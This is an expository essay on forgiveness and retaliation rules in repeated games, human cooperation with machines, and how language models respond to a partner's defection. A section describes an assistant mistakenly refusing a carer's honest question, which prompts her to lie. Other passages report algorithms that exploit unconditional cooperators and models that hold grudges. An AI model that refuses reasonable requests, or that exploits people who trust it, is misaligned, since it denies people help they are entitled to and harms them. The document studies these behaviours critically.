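Two tit-for-tat players keep retaliating after a mistaken defection because the one who made it treats the other's retaliation as a fresh offence. Contrite tit-for-tat avoids this by tracking whether each player is in good standing. A player loses good standing by defecting without cause and regains it by cooperating. A player following the rule defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not.

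Suppose Alice and Bob both follow this rule and Bob defects by mistake:

1. Bob gets 5 and Alice gets 0. Bob is now in bad standing.
2. Alice defects, which is justified, and Bob cooperates. Alice gets 5 and Bob gets 0, and Bob is back in good standing.
3. Both cooperate.

Each of them loses one point over the two rounds because of the error. In a shop, an agent that has charged a customer twice would accept the customer withholding the next payment and wouldn't treat it as theft.

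Contrition works well after a player's own accidental defection, but only if both players agree about what happened. Suppose Bob cooperates but Alice wrongly records a defection. She punishes him, believing she is justified. Bob has done nothing wrong, so he considers her defection unprovoked and punishes it. Each now mistakes the other's punishment for a new offence, and they take turns defecting as two tit-for-tat players would.

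Murase and Baek looked for what they call "friendly rivals", rules that recover from errors and never earn less than their partner in the long run, whatever the partner does. No fixed rule that remembers one round qualifies, and only 8 of the 65,536 that remember two rounds do. A supercomputer search of the roughly 18 billion billion fixed rules that remember three rounds found about seven trillion that qualify.

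The one they recommend is CAPRI, named after its five parts:

1. Cooperate if both players have cooperated for three rounds.
2. Accept punishment after mistakenly defecting from mutual cooperation.
3. Punish a partner's defection from mutual cooperation once, then cooperate again.
4. Recover cooperation when either player cooperates after mutual defection.
5. In all other cases, defect.

After a single error, two CAPRI players recover with one punishment, exactly as two contrite players do. Against a steady defector, CAPRI gets 0 in one round and 1 in each round after that. If the defector starts cooperating after a long run of mutual defection, CAPRI starts cooperating one round later. These properties don't depend on the exact payoffs. Murase and Baek add that an agent can safely announce that it plays CAPRI, since no partner can use the knowledge to get ahead, and a partner who knows the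 rule does best by cooperating.

However, CAPRI can punish a reformed partner forever. Murase and Baek's table of CAPRI's moves gives the following sequence when Bob defects from mutual cooperation twice in a row and then cooperates steadily:

| Round | Bob | Alice (CAPRI) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Cooperates |
| 2 | Defects | Defects |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects |
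| 5 and later | Cooperates | Defects |

Alice gets 5 a round from the third round on, and only further errors or defections can end this. If Bob had defected three times before reforming, she would have cooperated again in the fifth round. He reformed one round too soon for the fourth part of the rule, which applies only when a first cooperative move follows enough rounds of defection.

Alice can also end up exploiting unconditional cooperators. If she defects by mistake against one, she cooperates in the next round, but the other player doesn't punish her. The fifth part then applies, and she defects from then on. Murase and Baek count this as a strength, for the same evolutionary reason that Masuda and Nakamura gave for their learners.

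In Murase and Baek's simulated populations, CAPRI displaced its competitors under almost all the conditions they tried, but those competitors reacted only to a partner's last move. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2020) extends CAPRI to groups and finds that, with three or four players, it behaves much like a strategy that always defects against most partners that remember only one round.

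### Keeping a running balance

An agent using cumulative reciprocity keeps a count instead of remembering recent moves. In *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) define this count, d, as how many more times the partner has defected than the agent has. The agent cooperates as long as d is no higher than a tolerance Δ, and defects otherwise.

With a tolerance of 1, Bob's first mistaken defection brings d to 1, and Alice keeps cooperating. A second brings d to 2, so Alice defects once while Bob cooperates. This returns d to 1, and both resume cooperating. If Bob instead defects every round, he exploits Alice twice, after which d stays at 2 and both defect. If he later starts cooperating, Alice defects the first time he does so and then cooperates.

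The count also limits what a partner can gain. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection each give both players the same score, so a player gains on the other only in rounds when it alone defects, by T − S = 5 points each time. Without errors, d can't exceed Δ + 1, so with a tolerance of 1 no partner can finish more than 10 points ahead. Over a long game that lead is negligible per round, so both players average the same. Since they can't both average more than 3, a partner can't average more by defecting than by cooperating.

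Li and colleagues prove that long-run payoffs remain equal even when errors occur. Two copies of the rule also cooperate reliably. With a tolerance of 1, the paper's formula gives a cooperation rate of 98.7% when 1% of moves go wrong and 87.2% when 10% do, compared with 50% in both cases for two tit-for-tat players. The rule does less well with some other cooperative partners, such as Pavlov. When errors occur in that pairing, all four combinations of cooperation and defection become equally common.

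The balance does not fade with time, so a partner who used up the tolerance in the first two rounds will still face retaliation for the next slip, even after a thousand rounds of cooperation. Li and colleagues also simulated a version that gives less weight to the past, which would soften this.

To test whether people play this way, the researchers then had 172 participants play the repeated dilemma in pairs, half of them in a version that reversed 10% of moves. They compared each participant's first 20 decisions with eight rules, including tit-for-tat, Pavlov and CAPRI. Without errors, all eight predicted behaviour equally well. With errors, only cumulative reciprocity with a tolerance of 3 correctly predicted all 20 decisions for a substantial share of participants. But the screen showed participants every round how often each player had cooperated so far, which may have encouraged them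 to keep count.

Counting may also discard useful information, since a count can't distinguish five defections scattered over a year from five in the past week. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Cooperation in Society* (2024) describes research in which rules that considered a partner's whole sequence of recent moves led to more cooperation than rules that only counted. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025) proposes a different tally, which tracks how consistent the two players' actions have been with each other.

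### How people play when moves can go wrong

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people at Harvard play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas with different partners. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main conditions, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players knew when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the group.

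The researchers distinguish leniency, which is not retaliating against a first defection, from forgiveness, which is returning to cooperation after retaliating. The forgiveness rate of generous tit-for-tat is closer to what they call leniency. The table shows how common both were when cooperation gave the partner 8 points.

| Share of moves reversed | Continued cooperating after a first defection | Returned to cooperation after retaliating |
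|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 66% | 32% |

Many participants said they gave their partner the benefit of the doubt after a first defection because they thought it was probably an error. They were more lenient when errors were possible, although the difference between no errors and an error rate of 1 in 8 was only marginally significant. It is unclear why they were more lenient at the lower error rate than at the higher one.

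Fudenberg and colleagues inferred people's strategies by estimating what mix of 20 candidate rules best explained their choices. In the noisy games where cooperation could be sustained, most participants played lenient rules, such as tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, and versions of grim trigger that wait for two or three bad rounds. Nobody appeared to use Pavlov, even in the game where theory favoured it.

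Leniency also raised expected earnings when cooperation gave the partner 8 points. Tit-for-two-tats had the highest expected earnings of any rule in use, at 29.7 points per game, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat, 24.0 for grim trigger and 21.0 for steady defection. Its lead over tit-for-tat was only 0.7 points, but it led grim trigger, which never forgives, by 5.7. When cooperation gave the partner only 3 points, the ranking reversed, and steady defection earned the most.

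Tit-for-two-tats succeeded partly because nobody took full advantage of it. It never punishes a partner who defects every other round. With the tournament payoffs and no errors, that partner averages 4 points a round and the lenient player 1.5. Fudenberg and colleagues included this alternating strategy among their candidates and found that almost none of their Harvard participants used it. A rule that does well among those participants could do badly once people learned its weakness, as Claudius did when journalists shared tricks that worked on it.

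In the most rewarding noisy game, 16% of participants defected in more than 85% of all rounds. Meeting someone who opened with cooperation didn't make them more cooperative in the next game. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that they hardly ever tried cooperating and so couldn't learn its benefits, which is the same problem distrustful people face when feedback is selective. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists one successful replication of the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

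### Starting with high aspirations

The rules so far are fixed in advance, but Jacob Crandall's algorithms learn which rule to use. They build on the aspiration learners described earlier, starting with S, an algorithm by Stimpson and Goodrich. S repeats a move if the payoff met its aspiration level, and otherwise picks a move at random. That level starts high and moves slowly towards recent payoffs, closing 1% of the gap each round in Crandall's later work.

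Suppose two S learners start with an aspiration of 5 in the tournament game. At first only exploitation satisfies them, and it never lasts, because the exploited player keeps changing moves. While they search, they average about 2 a round, so their aspirations fall to 3 after about 110 rounds. From then on, a round of mutual cooperation satisfies both players, and they keep cooperating. Mutual defection gives each player only 1, so they can't get stuck in it while their aspirations are still that high.

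Crandall and Goodrich describe S as learning to cooperate with other S learners without exposing itself to exploitation, even though it knows neither the game nor the other player's moves. Against a player who always defects, S takes time to protect itself. It averages a payoff of 0.5 a round while it searches, and its aspiration takes about 220 rounds to fall from 5 to 1. S cooperates in about half of those rounds, so the defector exploits it about 110 times before S settles on defection. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* proves that S does well with other S learners only under certain conditions on the game and the players' initial aspirations.

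S++ applies the same idea to whole strategies, which Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, calls experts. Some experts lead, by proposing a pattern of play and punishing departures from it. Others follow, by adapting to what the partner does. In the prisoner's dilemma there are four leaders and eight followers. S++ chooses among them as follows:

1. It calculates each expert's potential, roughly the payoff that expert can hope for if the partner responds sensibly.
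2. It sets its aspiration to the highest potential.
3. It considers only experts whose potential is at least as high as its aspiration, and uses S to pick one.
4. After playing, it moves the aspiration slightly towards the payoff it received. If ambitious experts keep disappointing, more modest ones become eligible.
5. If the expert that plays the best response to the partner's observed habits is eligible and has paid at least as well as the others, S++ uses that one.
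6. If total earnings ever fall too far below what the safest strategy would have guaranteed, S++ uses only the safest strategy.

In Crandall's version of the game, the payoffs are 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The leader that proposes mutual cooperation keeps a "guilt" score for its partner, starting at zero, and punishes the partner by defecting whenever the score is positive. A partner who defects gets 1, which is 0.4 more than the agreed 0.6. The leader adds another 0.1 for the first offence, so the score is 0.5. If the partner then cooperates while the leader defects, it gets 0, which is 0.6 below the agreed payoff, and the score returns to zero. If it keeps defecting, it gets 0.2 each round and the punishment lasts one round longer. A steady defector would therefore average about 0.47 against this leader, less than the 0.6 for cooperating.

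Crandall tested the method in ten games against twelve other algorithms. He measured "disappointment", the gap between what the agent earned and what it would have earned by following its best expert from the start. With S++, the average gap fell below 0.05 within 1,000 rounds, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. But this measure counts only the agent's own payoff, so low disappointment against an unconditional cooperator means exploiting them.

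Crandall also proves that no algorithm can guarantee low disappointment against every partner. His example is a partner who rewards one secret sequence of 100 opening moves with permanent cooperation and punishes any other with permanent defection. A grim partner poses a milder version of the problem, since an agent that defects even once as an experiment can't restore cooperation.

The safety guard in the last step comes from *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011). It keeps the long-run average payoff from falling below the safe level, but it acts late. Crandall set the permitted shortfall at 100 points. Steady defection guarantees 0.2 a round, so even an agent that earned nothing would need more than 500 rounds to trigger the guard. The agent's falling aspiration would normally change its behaviour much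 sooner.

The guard is also irreversible as Crandall defines it, because it applies if the shortfall has ever exceeded the limit. The safest strategy in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect, so an agent that has triggered the guard will defect forever, even if its partner later starts cooperating. A designer could avoid this by letting the guard lapse once the agent has recovered its losses, or by having the agent occasionally test whether its partner has changed. Crandall and others have since paired S++ with people.

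### The rules compared

The table assumes the tournament payoffs and long games. "One error" means a single mistaken defection in a game between two copies of the rule. A "reformed defector" is a partner who starts cooperating steadily after a long run of defections.

| Rule | One error | Steady defector | Reformed defector | Unconditional cooperator | Must remember or observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
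| Tit-for-tat | Alternating defections until another error | 0 once, then 1 | Cooperates a round later | Cooperates | Partner's last move |
| Grim trigger | Permanent defection | 0 once, then 1 | Never cooperates | Exploits them after their first slip | Whether the partner has ever defected |
| Pavlov | One round of mutual defection | 0.5 on average | Cooperates at once or exploits them, depending on timing | Exploits them after its own slip | Both last moves |
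| Generous tit-for-tat | Two retaliations on average | 0.67 on average | Cooperates within a round | Cooperates | Partner's last move and the payoffs |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | One retaliation | 0 once, then 1 | Cooperates a round later | Cooperates | Both players' standing |
| CAPRI | One retaliation | 0 once, then 1 | Cooperates a round later | Exploits them after its own slip | Both players' last three moves |
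| Cumulative reciprocity, tolerance 1 | No retaliation | 0 twice, then 1 | Cooperates a round later | Cooperates, with occasional retaliation for slips | The running balance |
| Tit-for-two-tats | No retaliation | 0 twice, then 1 | Cooperates a round later | Cooperates | Partner's last two moves |
| S++ | Depends on the expert in use | About 1 eventually | Uncertain, and never once the guard applies | Tends to exploit them | Both players' moves and payoffs |

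For an agent that serves people, contrite tit-for-tat and cumulative reciprocity look the most suitable. Both stop a steady defector quickly, resume cooperating with one who reforms, and don't try to exploit trusting partners. Contrite tit-for-tat suits settings with reliable records of who did what. Cumulative reciprocity keeps a running balance, so it tolerates misunderstandings better, because a single disputed defection needn't provoke a response. Generous tit-for-tat is simpler than both, but it keeps rewarding a steady defector a little in every round.

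None of these rules takes into account why a partner defected. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) simulates an agent that reasons about the other player's mind. This agent outcompeted existing fixed rules across a wider range of games and error rates. It could in principle treat a mistake and a betrayal differently from the start, but only if the partner's behaviour gives enough evidence to tell them apart.

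### Strangers and changing identities

All these protections rely on later rounds, in which the agent can withhold cooperation. If another round follows only with probability w, a partner who defects expects to lose less from retaliation. The safe forgiveness rate for generous tit-for-tat then becomes 1 − (T − R)/[w(R − S)], which is 1 − 2/(3w) with the tournament payoffs. The rate is 33% when another round is certain, 24% at w = 7/8, the continuation rate in Fudenberg's experiment, and zero at w = 2/3. Below that, a partner can gain by defecting every other round even against tit-for-tat, which never forgives.

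The guarantees for CAPRI and cumulative reciprocity concern averages over an endless game, so they are even less useful to an agent that meets people briefly. The 10-point cap under cumulative reciprocity is negligible over 1,000 rounds, but in a two-round relationship a defector takes 5 points each round and reaches the cap, while the agent gets nothing.

A partner who can change identity can keep every relationship short. By defecting once under each new name, they get a payoff of 5 every round from any rule that opens with cooperation. Opening with defection would prevent this, but it would punish every honest newcomer and could start a feud with partners who reciprocate.

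Charging for new identities works better. Against tit-for-tat or its generous and contrite versions, a fee of more than 2 points per identity makes defecting once and then starting afresh worse than cooperating. Cumulative reciprocity with a tolerance of 1 allows two unpunished defections, so the fee must exceed 4 points. An honest customer pays it once and can spread it over a long relationship. A deposit or a verified account could serve this purpose.

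The agent could also rely on other people's experience with a person. Schmid et al. (2021) show that generous tit-for-tat has a counterpart, "Generous Scoring", which uses the person's reputation in place of the agent's own history with them. This can protect an agent in a one-off encounter, but only if the reputation is accurate and the person can't discard it.

One identity can also cover several people, as when a new employee takes over a company's account or a family shares one. A running balance then counts one person's defections against another. An agent using cumulative reciprocity would make the newcomer accept a defection before it cooperated, and one using grim trigger would never cooperate with them.

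Even when people know they have a new partner, the last one influences them somewhat. Fudenberg and colleagues arranged their sessions so that no two participants met twice. When the computer reversed one move in eight, participants opened with cooperation 72% of the time if their last partner had opened with cooperation, and 65% of the time if that partner had opened with defection. The difference may be reasonable learning about the other people in the room. But the computer caused some of the opening defections, and the next partner had no part in them.

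## How people treat machines that cooperate with them

How forgiving an agent can safely be depends on how often the people it meets would take advantage of it. In many experiments, people cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial than with another person, a gap known as the machine penalty. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, describes the penalty as a recurrent finding, but its size varies a lot and researchers have sometimes found none.

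### Expecting cooperation and exploiting it

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to be selfish, or because they expect it to cooperate and see an easy gain. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested these explanations in nine experiments with 1,975 people from an online labour market. Each person played one game once, against either an anonymous human or an AI agent. In the first four experiments, the researchers told participants that the AI was being developed to reason much as humans do, and made it cooperate as often as people had.

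In their trust game, the first player can stop, which pays both players 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player can then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents, so a betrayal earned an extra 60 cents. The researchers also used the prisoner's dilemma and two related games, Chicken and Stag Hunt. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst result for both players. In Stag Hunt, the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate.

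| Game and role | Expected a human / an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human / an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% / 55% | 74% / 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% |
| Chicken | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. The clearest case is the second players in the trust game. They already knew that their partner had trusted them, so fear of being let down can't explain why only 34% of them repaid the AI.

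People cooperated significantly less with the AI than with a human only in games where defecting against a cooperator earned a player more points than cooperating. In Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperating machine outscores it but ends up with 50 points fewer than if they had cooperated. People cooperated about as often with the AI as with a human in that game, so a wish to beat the machine is probably not the main reason they defected in the others.

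The last experiment used a new game in which the second player could do the first player a kindness with no prospect of extra profit. The first player then either split four stars evenly or kept them all. Of the first players helped by a human, 43% shared, compared with 22% of those helped by an AI. People who kept everything felt significantly less guilty if their partner was an AI. In a variant of the trust game, the researchers told some participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it.

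To maximize its points, a machine that plays first in the trust game should trust its partner only if the chance of repayment exceeds 30/70, or about 43%. Trusting earns an average of 53 points at the 75% repayment rate seen between humans, but only 24 at the 34% rate that the AI actually met, which is less than the 30 it would get by stopping at once. A machine that learned what to expect from games between humans would therefore trust too much, while one that learned from its own partners would be right to stop. Karpus and colleagues suggest that machines that learn to expect less cooperation from humans may become less cooperative too.

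Whether a machine should trust people may depend on the country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) gave 600 people in Japan the same trust game and prisoner's dilemma, and compared them with the earlier American participants. In Japan, 56% of second players reciprocated the AI's trust, and 66% reciprocated a human's. By the same calculation, trusting would earn the machine 39 points in Japan, so it should trust people there. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated 41% of the time with humans and 42% with the AI. Those who exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States.

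Karpus and colleagues' conclusion that exploitation of this kind is absent in Japan is a little strong. In both games combined, among people who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 61% cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human. That difference isn't statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States. The Japanese data date from the summer of 2021, before most people had talked to a language model.

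### What people do when they learn it is a machine

Experimenters can separate the effect of a partner's label from the effect of its behaviour by mislabelling some partners. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either another person or S++, Crandall's algorithm for choosing among strategies. They gave about half the participants a false description of their partner.

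People cooperated with the bot, S++, in 46% of rounds and with humans in 41%, averaged over whether they were told their partner was a bot or a human. S++ did best when it was presented as human, and disclosing that it was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel its advantage. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but by the second and third rounds people cooperated less with partners labeled as bots, whether those partners had so far cooperated or defected. The researchers told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this had no effect.

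Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tracked the aspiration level of the bot, S++. It started at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and fell over the 50 rounds with people. It fell further when people knew they were playing a bot. In simulated games between two copies of S++, the level stayed much higher. A lower aspiration level makes S++ less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. The study therefore measured a learning agent coming to expect less from people because of how they treated it.

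The bot's lower aspiration was roughly accurate, since it followed the payoffs the bot was getting. The aspiration also reset to 3 at the start of each game, so one person's defections didn't lower it for the next person.

Disclosure had a smaller effect in a more recent experiment with ChatGPT. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of a real participant. That participant received the money, so exploiting the AI meant taking from a person. Even so, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was lower when ChatGPT made the other player's decision (49%) than when the human did (56%). In the trust game, 62% trusted ChatGPT's decision and 74% trusted a human's.

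Mistrust mattered more here than in the American experiments of 2021, since participants rated the AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than humans. Previous experience with ChatGPT didn't significantly reduce the losses. However, when people couldn't tell whether a human or ChatGPT had made the decision, they treated their partner as well as they treated a known human, even though they expected many players to delegate.

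Whether a partner is labelled human or AI may matter less in groups. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that when people received only anonymous feedback on the group as a whole, the group's behaviour predicted their cooperation, but their partners' labels did not.

### Machines that can talk

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) found in *Cooperating with machines* that when S++ couldn't communicate, it and a human partner reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds across four repeated games. Human pairs didn't cooperate consistently either. The researchers then built S#, a version that sends and responds to messages from a fixed list, such as proposals, praise and threats. In their final study, 66 volunteers played three games, and messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation both between humans and between humans and S#.

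The interface hid who the partner was, and many participants couldn't tell S# from a person, so the study shows how people treat partners who may be human. It doesn't show that messages would get people to cooperate with a partner they know is a machine. Many human players stopped cooperating after cooperation was established, and a sizable share broke some of their promises, while S# seldom did either. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if the people had been as loyal and honest as S#, human pairs would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S#. Some of the bad faith a machine meets is therefore the same bad faith people show each other.

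In two experiments from 2026, people could talk freely with a language model and knew it was one. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 students at two British universities play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas each, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Most of the students played against GPT-5.2, and they cooperated in 49% of rounds when they couldn't chat, 84% when they could chat once before each game, and 85% when they could chat before every round. The researchers estimate that 40% of participants followed a strategy of always defecting when they couldn't chat, but almost nobody did when they could.

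Participants who could chat before every round cooperated about eight percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person. Anwar and Georgalos found no machine penalty when people could talk, but they ran no human pairs without chat, so they can't tell whether chat removed a penalty or there was none to begin with. They ran the sessions with chat and an AI partner at Lancaster, and the silent sessions and human pairs at Birmingham. A difference between the two groups of students is unlikely to explain the 35-point rise, but it could explain the eight-point gap.

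Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, got a less cheerful result from 1,152 people. Their participants exchanged messages with a partner, played one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and then moved to a new partner, ten times in all. One group met only other people. The rest met only agents of a single type:

- "Cooperative" agents aimed to help the human and almost always cooperated.
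- "Fair" agents balanced their own interest against the common one, with slightly more weight on their own. They usually cooperated but sometimes broke a promise.
- "Selfish" agents usually defected.

Participants cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other humans, but significantly less often with cooperative and selfish agents. They broke their promises to every type of agent more often than to humans. Among participants who met cooperative agents, some expected other people to return the cooperation and some expected them to exploit it.

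Wang and colleagues suggest that occasional broken promises are associated with more human cooperation. Their curve pools all three types of agent, which also differed in how they talked and reasoned, so it can't show that breaking promises helps. A simpler explanation is that people learn over ten rounds that they can safely exploit agents that never defect. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns of the same problem on a larger scale, where exploitation may become normal if rules require AI systems to cooperate with every user.

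The students in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment almost always kept their promises to cooperate, probably because they had more to lose. Defecting against a cooperator earned them 7 extra points, but each later round of mutual defection left them 13 points worse off, and GPT-5.2 did retaliate. In Wang's experiment, the partner couldn't retaliate because the game lasted only one round. Using an assistant once, when it can't withhold anything later, is closer to Wang's setting.

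### From players to users

In the game, 66% of American second players kept the AI's money, but every second player stood to gain by doing so. Most requests to an assistant offer no such gain, so the 66% can't be taken as the share of users who would cheat an assistant. If one user in fifty could profit by misleading the assistant, and two thirds of those would do it, about 1.3% of all users would mislead it. The experiments help estimate the two-thirds figure, but not how many users could profit. The second players also told no lies, since the rules openly allowed them to keep the money.

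Developers' reports on real use don't show how often users deceive AI systems. Usage reports can describe a sample of all conversations, but sorting conversations by task doesn't reveal which users lied. Threat reports describe accounts that investigators caught. They help show how people misuse a system, but not how common misuse is, because they leave out ordinary conversations and deceptions that worked. Andon Labs counted daily attempts to fool its vending machines, but calculating a rate would also require the number of honest dealings.

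Misuse can be rare among users but common among messages, or the reverse, because one banned account may have sent thousands of messages. Misusing an assistant also differs from deceiving it. Someone who openly asks for a fake invoice is planning to cheat a third party but has told the assistant the truth. The 2026 review of human-machine behaviour cites evidence that delegating to machines can make dishonesty easier, because a machine may carry out instructions that a human would refuse.

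Running an automatic detector over every conversation would provide the total needed to calculate a rate, but when the behaviour is rare, the detector's errors can greatly distort the result. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is deceptive, and the detector flags 95% of those and 1% of honest ones. It flags 1.09% of all conversations, eleven times the true rate, and only 9% of the flagged ones are deceptive. A developer could correct for this if it knew the detector's error rates exactly. But if it believed that the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest conversations when the real figure was 1%, its corrected estimate would be 0.63%, still six times too high.

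Checking a random sample works better where the facts become known later. A shop with reliable delivery records could audit 200 refund claims chosen at random. If four were false, its best estimate would be that 2% of all refund claims are false, with a plausible range of roughly 0.5% to 5%. An assistant usually has no such records to check what users say about their jobs or their reasons.

### One false statement, four motives

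Even a perfect count of false statements wouldn't measure exploitation. Suppose a user says she is a nurse and asks how much of a common sedative is dangerous. She isn't a nurse. She could be:

- exploiting the assistant, because she means to harm someone and thinks the claim will get her an answer;
- testing it, to find out whether it checks such claims;
- joking, with no interest in the answer;
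- getting past a mistaken refusal, because she looks after her father, who takes the drug, and the assistant turned down her honest question a minute ago.

The joker may not expect anyone to believe her. The other three mean to deceive, so they act in bad faith as defined here, but only the first plans any harm. The tester's lie is a poor guide to what ordinary users want. The carer's lie is mainly evidence about the assistant, which refused a reasonable request and then rewarded the carer for lying.

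Mistaken refusals can therefore cause some of the lies that seem to justify them. A warier assistant will turn away more honest people, and some of them will lie when they try again. False statements will then become more common, even though the users are the same. A developer could estimate this effect by randomly giving some users a less restrictive version and comparing how often each group makes false claims.

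## How language models respond when a partner defects

In each round of a repeated game, the experimenter sends the language model the rules, the moves so far and a request for its next move. The model's weights don't change as it plays, so a defection affects its later moves only while the record of it is in the prompt. The next game starts with an empty record, so the experiments below show how a model treats a partner who has defected, but not whether it then treats other partners worse.

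### GPT-4 and the partner who defected once

The best-known result comes from GPT-4, a model now several generations old. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had it play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each player got 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator got 10, and the cooperator got nothing. One partner was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the rest, finishing with 90 points to the program's 10. If GPT-4 had retaliated once and then gone back to cooperating, each would have finished with 74.

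The single defection explains GPT-4's play better than the announced ending does. Akata and colleagues note that permanent defection is the equilibrium when both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both players should defect then, which removes the reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to round one. By that reasoning, GPT-4 should have defected from the start against any partner, but it cooperated for all ten rounds with a program that always cooperated.

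The researchers changed the order and names of the options, the units of payment and the cover story, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly every version. Information about the partner changed its behavior more. When they told GPT-4 that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. When they told it that the partner sometimes makes mistakes, it went back to cooperating after the defection. People in Fudenberg's experiment were also more lenient when errors were possible.

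Another prompt had GPT-4 predict the other player's move before choosing its own. In games with 195 people, this slightly raised the rate of mutual cooperation but did not significantly change the people's scores.

### Twenty-five models after a defection

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Ten were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Overall cooperation in those ten ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

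Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated in the round after its partner cooperated or defected. The rate after a defection is the forgiveness rate, q. If q is constant, the chance that the model cooperates at least once in nine rounds with a partner who keeps defecting is 1 − (1 − q)⁹. The last column gives this chance for nine of the models.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Rounds observed after a defection | At least one renewed offer in nine rounds |
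|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 179 | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | 227 | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 1,875 | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 181 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 195 | 13% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 1,726 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 248 | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 1,957 | 90% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2,359 | 9% |

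Most of these models respond strongly to what their partner did, but GPT-5 Nano hardly responds at all. It defects against everybody, so its 1.0% can't be attributed to bad treatment. Gemini 3 Flash is the closest to grim trigger, because it usually returns cooperation and almost never resumes it after a defection.

Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and most of the Claude models "strict reciprocators", whose forgiveness rates of 4% to 9% "prevent permanent lock-in to mutual defection after a single transgression". In an endless game, any rate above zero, including Gemini 3 Flash's 0.3%, would prevent lock-in by eventually producing an offer to cooperate, but most of Affonso's games lasted only ten rounds.

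Suppose two copies of a model always return cooperation and forgive 4.5% of defections. If one defects by mistake, they take turns defecting, as tit-for-tat players do, until one of them forgives. The chance of that within nine rounds is 34%, and the average wait is 22 rounds, more than twice the length of the game. Mutual defection is harder to leave because both copies must forgive, and the chance of that within nine rounds is about 12%. With a forgiveness rate of one third, the limit for generous tit-for-tat under the tournament payoffs, the alternating defections would end within nine rounds 97% of the time. The Claude models' forgiveness rates are therefore too low to keep them from getting stuck in defection in most games of this length.

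The two groups are also hard to separate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 8 of the 179 rounds that followed a defection and Gemini 3 Pro in 5 of 181, a difference that chance could easily produce. GPT-4.1 did so in 3 of 195 and meets the paper's criteria for a grudge-holder, but Affonso counts it as a strict reciprocator. The frontier models played each fixed opponent only once per game, so their rates are imprecise. Claude Opus 4.6's rate could plausibly be anything from roughly 2% to 9%, which puts its chance of a renewed offer between about 19% and 55%.

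A more serious problem is that each rate pools all opponents, including some that always defect, and continuing to defect against those is correct. A steady defector also supplies nine of the relevant rounds in a ten-round game, while a partner who slips once supplies one. A model that forgave 40% of first defections and none after that would average about 4.5% against a steady defector, which is the figure for Claude Opus 4.6. The nine-round calculation would then be seriously wrong, because the model would be fairly tolerant of a single mistake but would never forgive a second.

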